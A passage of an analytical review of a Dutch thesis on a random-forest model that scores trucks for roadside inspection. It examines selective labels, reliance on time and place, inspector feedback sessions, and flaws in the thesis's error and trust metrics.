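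The model is a random forest, a set of 1,500 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree puts a truck through a series of yes-or-no tests and then votes "violation" or "compliant". The truck's score is the share of trees that vote "violation", so a score of 0.9 means "violation" with a confidence of 0.9, and a score of 0.1 means "compliant" with the same confidence. Hoogland chose this simple measure partly because of Bakker's earlier work on ship inspections, *Determine and explain confidence in predicting violations on inland ships in the Netherlands* (2020). The thesis doesn't report whether the scores were calibrated.

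The data covered 8,584 roadside inspections between May 2017 and October 2020, and inspectors had found a violation in 2,830 of them (33.0%). The data scientists added information from vehicle, licence and company registers, and from road sensors that weigh passing trucks at ten locations. They left out foreign trucks because the Dutch registers contain little information about them, although nearly two-thirds of the inspected number plates were foreign.

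A random forest has a built-in test called the out-of-bag error, which is the error rate when each truck is classified using only trees that weren't trained on it. The first model's out-of-bag error was 32.25%. Calling every truck compliant would have given an error of 32.97%, so the model made only about seven fewer mistakes per 1,000 trucks. Overall error is a harsh test for a tool that only has to pick out a few trucks a day. Precision, the share of flagged trucks that were in violation, is closer to what inspectors need, and it was 56.8%.

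### Labels only for trucks that inspectors stopped

Every label came from a truck that an inspector had chosen to stop. Such selective labels can mislead a classifier even when each one is correct, because the inspectors' reasons for stopping a truck may be missing from the data. Suppose that 1,000 trucks from old firms and 1,000 from young firms pass a checkpoint. From the old firms, inspectors stop only trucks that are visibly sagging under their load, and from the young firms they stop trucks at random:

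| | Old firms | Young firms |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks passing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trucks in violation | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Trucks stopped | 10 | 100 |
| Violations among trucks stopped | 6 (60%) | 20 (20%) |

If the data include the firm's age but not the sagging, a model will learn that trucks from old firms are three times as risky as those from young firms, when they are really a tenth as risky. Testing the model on held-out inspections won't reveal the mistake, because inspectors chose those trucks the same way. The pneumonia data had a similar fault, since hospitals had given asthmatic patients extra care.

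The Dutch data met the conditions for this kind of mistake. Inspectors told the data scientists that they look for sagging vehicles, deformed tyres, rust and rushed driving, none of which the model could use directly. They also tend to record more details about a truck after finding a violation, so the amount of information in a record may partly indicate whether the inspector found one. Hoogland acknowledges that the data show risk only "in the eyes of the inspector" and that the model may perform differently on the road.

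Stopping some trucks at random would provide a fair test. If about 10% of all trucks were in violation, 500 random stops would measure that rate to within about three percentage points. But according to a Dutch parliamentary paper, the ILT concentrates on the highest-risk firms and considers this more effective than checking an arbitrary number of trucks. That may well be the best way to catch offenders, but it leaves the data scientists without a representative sample.

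Other Dutch inspectorates combine the two approaches. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, half of all inspections in one model for enforcing the law on measuring instruments are random. The Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour authority, uses the results of random inspections to improve its model for asbestos removal. *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies*, another Delft thesis, studies how to combine random and risk-based inspections. *Reliable and Fair Machine Learning for Risk Assessment* (Pereira Barata, 2023) develops technical methods to counter bias in how inspectorates select cases.

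### Why did month and place matter so much?

The first model had 137 features. The month of the inspection was by far the most important, followed by its longitude, latitude and day of the week. Hoogland concluded that the model was predicting the inspectors' working habits more than the risk of individual trucks, since inspectors go where and when they expect to find violations.

These features also give a roadside inspector little help in choosing between trucks, because all the trucks passing a checkpoint on a given day share the same month, weekday and location. If violations are common near the city of Zwolle, for example, the model may raise the score of every truck there. This can still raise the model's measured precision, because the test data include inspections from many places and dates. Removing such features may therefore lower measured precision without making the model less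 useful to inspectors.

Hoogland tested the model on 1,716 inspections to see how these features affected confident errors. The model got 534 wrong, and Hoogland examined the 50 errors with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring errors were false alarms, mostly around Zwolle, where inspectors had found the most violators. The low-scoring errors were missed violations, mostly in other areas. High-confidence errors were also relatively common in April and September and at weekends.

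The maps are good evidence that the model relied on location. The monthly pattern is weaker evidence, because 100 errors spread over 12 months come to about eight a month, and some months will stand out by chance. The weekend figures are also uncertain, because few inspections took place at weekends.

### Can a second model predict the errors?

Hoogland also trained a second random forest to predict which of the first model's answers were wrong. The second model used the same 1,716 test inspections, relabelled "correct" or "error". If it worked, it could warn inspectors about unreliable scores and show which features to investigate.

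The second model, which predicted whether the first was correct or in error on each truck, had an out-of-bag error of 32.46%. Always predicting "correct" would have done slightly better, because the first model was wrong on 534 of the 1,716 trucks, or 31.1%. The thesis reports a precision of 0.702 for the second model without stating which label this describes, but it is almost certainly "correct". Compared with always predicting "correct", each "error" prediction avoids one mistake if it is right and adds one if it is wrong, so if 70% of them had been right, the total error would have been below 31.1%. A precision of 0.702 is only slightly better than the 0.689 that always predicting "correct" would give.

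This result isn't surprising, because the second model was the same kind of classifier as the first and used the same features. If those features could pick out a large group of trucks on which the first model was usually wrong, the first model could probably have learned to give the opposite answer for that group. The error-predicting model in Beat the Machine had an advantage because players had searched the web for new examples. A second model could still help rank cases, for instance by finding trucks with a 45% chance of error instead of the usual 31%. But one would have to compare it with ranking them by the first model's confidence.

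The second model therefore gives only weak clues about the causes of errors. Hoogland applied it to the original training data, and it gave 26 trucks a score above 0.7 for "error". Many of these inspections were in July, and few were in April or September, the months that had stood out before. Hoogland doesn't report how many of the 26 predictions the first model had got wrong. The error-predicting model for the final version had an out-of-bag error of 24.28%. If the final version was wrong on about 23.4% of trucks, always predicting "correct" would again do at least as well.

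### What did the inspectors contribute?

Hoogland designed a series of three kinds of session. Exploratory sessions were for learning how inspectors work, in-depth sessions for choosing features, and analysis sessions for discussing individual predictions. The data scientists could then revise the model and begin again. In practice they went through the series once, with two exploratory sessions and one of each of the others:

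| Session | Inspectors present | Subject | Main changes that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a day at an inspection site | 4 dangerous-goods inspectors | How they work and whether a risk score would help | Stop predicting dangerous-goods violations |
| Exploratory: a three-hour interview | 7 road inspectors | Signs of overloading, excessive hours and illegal domestic transport by foreign trucks | Use more data from the weighing sites and on owners |
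| In-depth: an interview | 4 road inspectors | Time, place, cargo, ownership, maintenance and company structure | Add more on loads, driving patterns and bodywork defects |
| Analysis: a discussion of cases | 3 road inspectors | Eight predictions | Add speeding and tachograph dates, and mark missing values clearly |

Four data scientists took part in each interview. In the first interview, two coordinators also kept the discussion on track. The data scientists asked inspectors what they look for in each kind of violation, then gave them ten minutes to write down and rank the most important signs. In the second, they asked more specific questions, such as whether maintenance records indicate risk and what it means when a truck belongs to a leasing company.

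The day with the dangerous-goods inspectors led to the most important correction by revealing a problem that error analysis would not have found. These inspectors work separately from the others and choose trucks largely by the orange plates that vehicles carrying dangerous goods must display. They didn't need the model, so the data scientists had been training it partly to predict violations for people who wouldn't use it.

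The interviews also helped the team decide what to ignore. Inspectors estimated that about 40% of vehicles were leased and thought leasing wasn't necessarily a warning sign, though short-term rental could be. They didn't consider a foreign parent company relevant. They also pointed out that the ten weighing sites leave much of the country's north uncovered, so there would be less data for the model on trucks that drive mainly there.

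During the sessions, the data scientists couldn't watch the inspector pick trucks out of traffic because coronavirus rules prevented them from riding along. This selection was the step the model was meant to support and the source of the selective labels. When the data scientists asked inspectors how they choose trucks, the inspectors found it hard to explain and mostly referred to their experience.

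Hoogland's analysis of the data, not the inspectors, revealed that the model relied on month and place. The team then removed the month, weekday and coordinates of the inspection. They also expanded the data from the weighing sites, which brought the number of features to 195. Company age became the most important feature, followed by measures of overloading.

The new features included how often a truck passed the weighing sites on particular days and at particular hours. Hoogland notes that these had in effect replaced the weekday of the inspection. They are better than the old features because they describe the truck and can differ between two trucks at the same checkpoint. But inspectors often work near the weighing sites, so a truck's record there could still indicate where they stopped it. The team could have checked this by trying to predict where each truck was inspected from the new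 features.

The analysis session drew attention to company ages recorded as 0, which could mean a new company or missing information. The violation that the revised model missed with the most confidence involved a truck for which every feature shown was 0 because no data were available. The team replaced missing values with −100, which made them distinguishable from real zeros. For a decision tree, −1 would have worked almost as well. The classifier still lacks the missing information, however, and if inspectors record less about compliant trucks, it can learn to treat missing values as a sign of compliance.

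The final version also counted violations at a truck's company only if they were found before the roadside inspection. Earlier versions had included violations found afterwards, which gave the model information from the future. The weighing data may have the same problem, since they run from January 2018 to August 2019 and some inspections date from 2017, but the thesis doesn't mention a similar cut-off for them.

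### Why did the inspectors agree with the errors?

For the analysis session, the data scientists picked eight trucks and showed three inspectors a photograph and a description of each. The inspectors said whether they thought each truck was in violation and how sure they were. They then saw the model's score, the actual result and a SHAP chart of the features behind the score.

| Model's score | Model's answer | Result of the inspection |
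|---|---|---|
| 0.684 | Violation | Violation |
| 0.045 | Compliant | Violation |
| 0.914 | Violation | Compliant |
| 0.014 | Compliant | Compliant |
| 0.783 | Violation | Compliant |
| 0.516 | Violation | Compliant |
| 0.092 | Compliant | Violation |
| 0.850 | Violation | Violation |

The inspectors gave the same answer as the model every time, with similar confidence, so they were also wrong about five of the eight trucks. Hoogland describes all five as high-confidence errors, but the one at 0.516 would ordinarily count as a boundary error.

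The match was unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone who was right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's, would match all eight answers less than once in 1,000 attempts. The inspectors and the model must have had something in common, and it could have been any of several things.

The model and the inspectors had both learned from the ILT's past inspections. If both had learned that trucks from young companies are often in violation, both would overestimate the risk from a young company that follows the rules. They would also have little information about kinds of truck that inspectors rarely stop.

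The agreement could also have come from the way the data scientists presented the cases. They described each truck mostly by the features that had contributed most to the model's score. When the model was wrong, these were largely the features that had caused the error, so the inspectors saw evidence skewed towards the wrong answer. The photographs could have countered this, but evidently didn't. The inspectors also knew some of the trucks and companies and could look them up in their own system, though they usually answered before they had time to.

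Some of the errors may also have been unavoidable, because a truck with every sign of risk can still be compliant on the day of the inspection. Hoogland favours this explanation for some of the errors and suggests that later inspections might still find violations. That is possible, but only 676 of the vehicles in the data had more than one inspection, and 118 had repeat violations. The thesis doesn't compare the later records of trucks that the model had wrongly flagged with those of other compliant trucks.

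Whichever explanation is right, the session shows that relying on these experts for the true labels is risky. The data scientists knew that the five predictions were wrong only because someone had inspected the trucks. If they had relied on the inspectors' judgement instead, they would have recorded all five errors as correct predictions. Experts whose practice shaped the data can explain what a feature means or why a record is missing, as these inspectors did, but checking the model's confident predictions requires evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement.

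### Did the model improve?

The precision of the model fell from 56.8% to 52.1%, but its task had changed. Without the dangerous-goods violations, the base rate fell from 33.0% to 23.5%, so a lower precision could still be an improvement. Hoogland therefore compares precision with the base rate:

| | First model | Intermediate model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 33.0% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
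| Precision | 56.8% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Precision divided by base rate | 1.72 | 2.16 | 2.22 |
| Precision minus base rate | 23.8 points | 27.1 points | 28.6 points |
| Out-of-bag error | 32.25% | 23.53% | 23.37% |
| Error if every truck is "compliant" | 32.97% | 23.47% | 23.47% |

Hoogland reports a gain of 29%, which is the rise in the ratio. The difference rose by 4.8 percentage points. The ratio makes the change look larger partly because its maximum is higher when the base rate is lower: 4.3 at a base rate of 23.5%, compared with 3.0 at 33.0%. As a share of the greatest possible improvement over the base rate, the actual improvement barely changed, rising from 36% to 37%.

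Most of the 29% appeared in the intermediate model, when the team changed both the target and the features. The violations left in the new target may be easier to predict from company and weighing records than those involving dangerous goods. Training a model with the original features on the new target would have separated the two effects, but the thesis doesn't include that comparison.

Chance could also account for some of the differences. The thesis doesn't report how many trucks each model flagged, but if each flagged about 300, each precision figure would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The rise from 50.6% to 52.1% after the analysis session could then easily be due to chance, and even the 4.8-point gain would be uncertain.

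Out-of-bag error fell from 32.25% to 23.37%, almost entirely because the base rate of non-compliant trucks was lower. The final model made about one fewer mistake per 1,000 trucks than the rule of calling every truck compliant, and the intermediate model made slightly more mistakes than that rule.

The AUC figures are more encouraging and may show a modest improvement in ranking. The thesis gives 0.450 for the first model and 0.393 for the last, and describes AUC in the usual way, by which anything below 0.5 is worse than a random ranking. A model with these precision figures is unlikely to rank trucks that badly, so the numbers are probably areas under a different curve, which plots precision against the share of violators found. A random ranking scores about the base rate on that measure, so the first model would have beaten chance by 0.12 and the last by 0.16, although the change of target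 affects this comparison too.

### An average that can't count errors

To measure high-confidence errors, Hoogland took the most extreme 20% of each model's errors, half with the highest scores and half with the lowest, and averaged their confidence. A second measure did the same for the most extreme 5%. The last row below follows from the other two:

| Average confidence of errors | First model | Intermediate model | Final model |
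|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme 20% | 0.704 | 0.759 | 0.705 |
| Most extreme 5% | 0.780 | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| The 20% without the most extreme 5% | 0.679 | 0.732 | 0.663 |

This kind of average can't show whether high-confidence errors have become rarer, because it always includes the same fraction of the errors. Suppose a model makes 500 errors, 100 of them at a confidence of 0.80 and 400 at 0.55. The average over the most extreme 20% is 0.80. If a correction removes half of each group, the average is still 0.80, although only 50 errors remain at that confidence. If a bad update instead adds 500 new errors at 0.55, the most extreme 20% will include 100 errors at 0.55, and the average will fall to 0.675, which looks like an improvement even though the number of errors has doubled.

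The main figure rose only slightly, from 0.70435 to 0.70465. Hoogland still calls this an improvement, arguing that the lower base rate and the removal of features on which the model had relied too much would otherwise have made the figure worse. A lower base rate does push scores towards "compliant", which makes the model more confident when it misses a violation but less confident in its false alarms. The measure includes both kinds of error, so the net effect isn't obvious. Testing the original features on the new target would have helped here too.

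The figure for the most extreme 5% rose from 0.780 to 0.829, so confidence had increased in the errors that Hoogland considered most likely to cause doubts about the model. The main figure didn't show this because confidence fell slightly in the rest of the 20%. This increase is uncertain too, because the 5% is only about 27 errors in the first model's test. High-confidence errors became less extreme between the intermediate model and the final one, but this mostly reversed the increase that had followed the first round of changes.

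The number of high-confidence errors may still have fallen, because the final model had a lower overall error rate. Counting errors above a fixed confidence level, per 1,000 trucks, would have shown whether it did.

### Was trust measured?

Hoogland wanted the sessions to increase inspectors' trust in the model, and a short 2021 conference paper on the project, reprinted in the thesis, claims that they did. The evidence for this is that the inspectors agreed with the model on eight cases and found its decisions reasonable. The thesis reports no trust ratings from before or after the sessions, and no observations of inspectors using the scores at work.

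The inspectors' agreement with the model doesn't show that they trusted it. They gave their answers before they saw the model's, so those answers showed confidence in their own judgement. The session also didn't test whether they would rely on the model, because they never disagreed with it. Someone who already agrees with a model may also see little reason to use it.

If the session did increase trust, it's unclear whether the increase was warranted. Hoogland argues that the model's errors didn't reduce trust because the inspectors would have made the same ones. That may be how the inspectors felt, but an inspector who finds a model's mistakes reasonable is less likely to catch them. If the model's score confirms her first impression, she could become more certain without being right more often.

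Hoogland acknowledges many of the study's limitations, including the small number of inspectors, the effect of the photographs and the difficulty of getting inspectors to concentrate on data. The thesis recommends adding surveys and questionnaires, but a field trial would be more informative. Inspectors could see scores on some days and not others, and the ILT could compare how often they changed their minds and how often the trucks they stopped were in violation.

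### What became of the model?

The ILT's page in the Algorithm Register, last updated in December 2025, lists only one model, which helps inspectors choose inland vessels to check. The truck model's absence doesn't show that the ILT abandoned it. According to a parliamentary paper on the register, one part of the government told its organisations to publish at least one "impactful" algorithm in 2025, so a single entry may be only the minimum. According to another parliamentary paper, some inspection algorithms will stay out of the register because publishing them could make inspections less effective.

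The ILT has continued to work on such tools. According to ICAI's page on the *AI4Oversight Lab*, a Dutch research partnership, the ILT co-leads the lab and serves as a testing ground for AI in inspections. Inspectors still make the final decision, using the vessel model's risk score alongside other knowledge. The ILT notes that some vessels have never been inspected, so this model also has to score types of cases for which it may have no labels.
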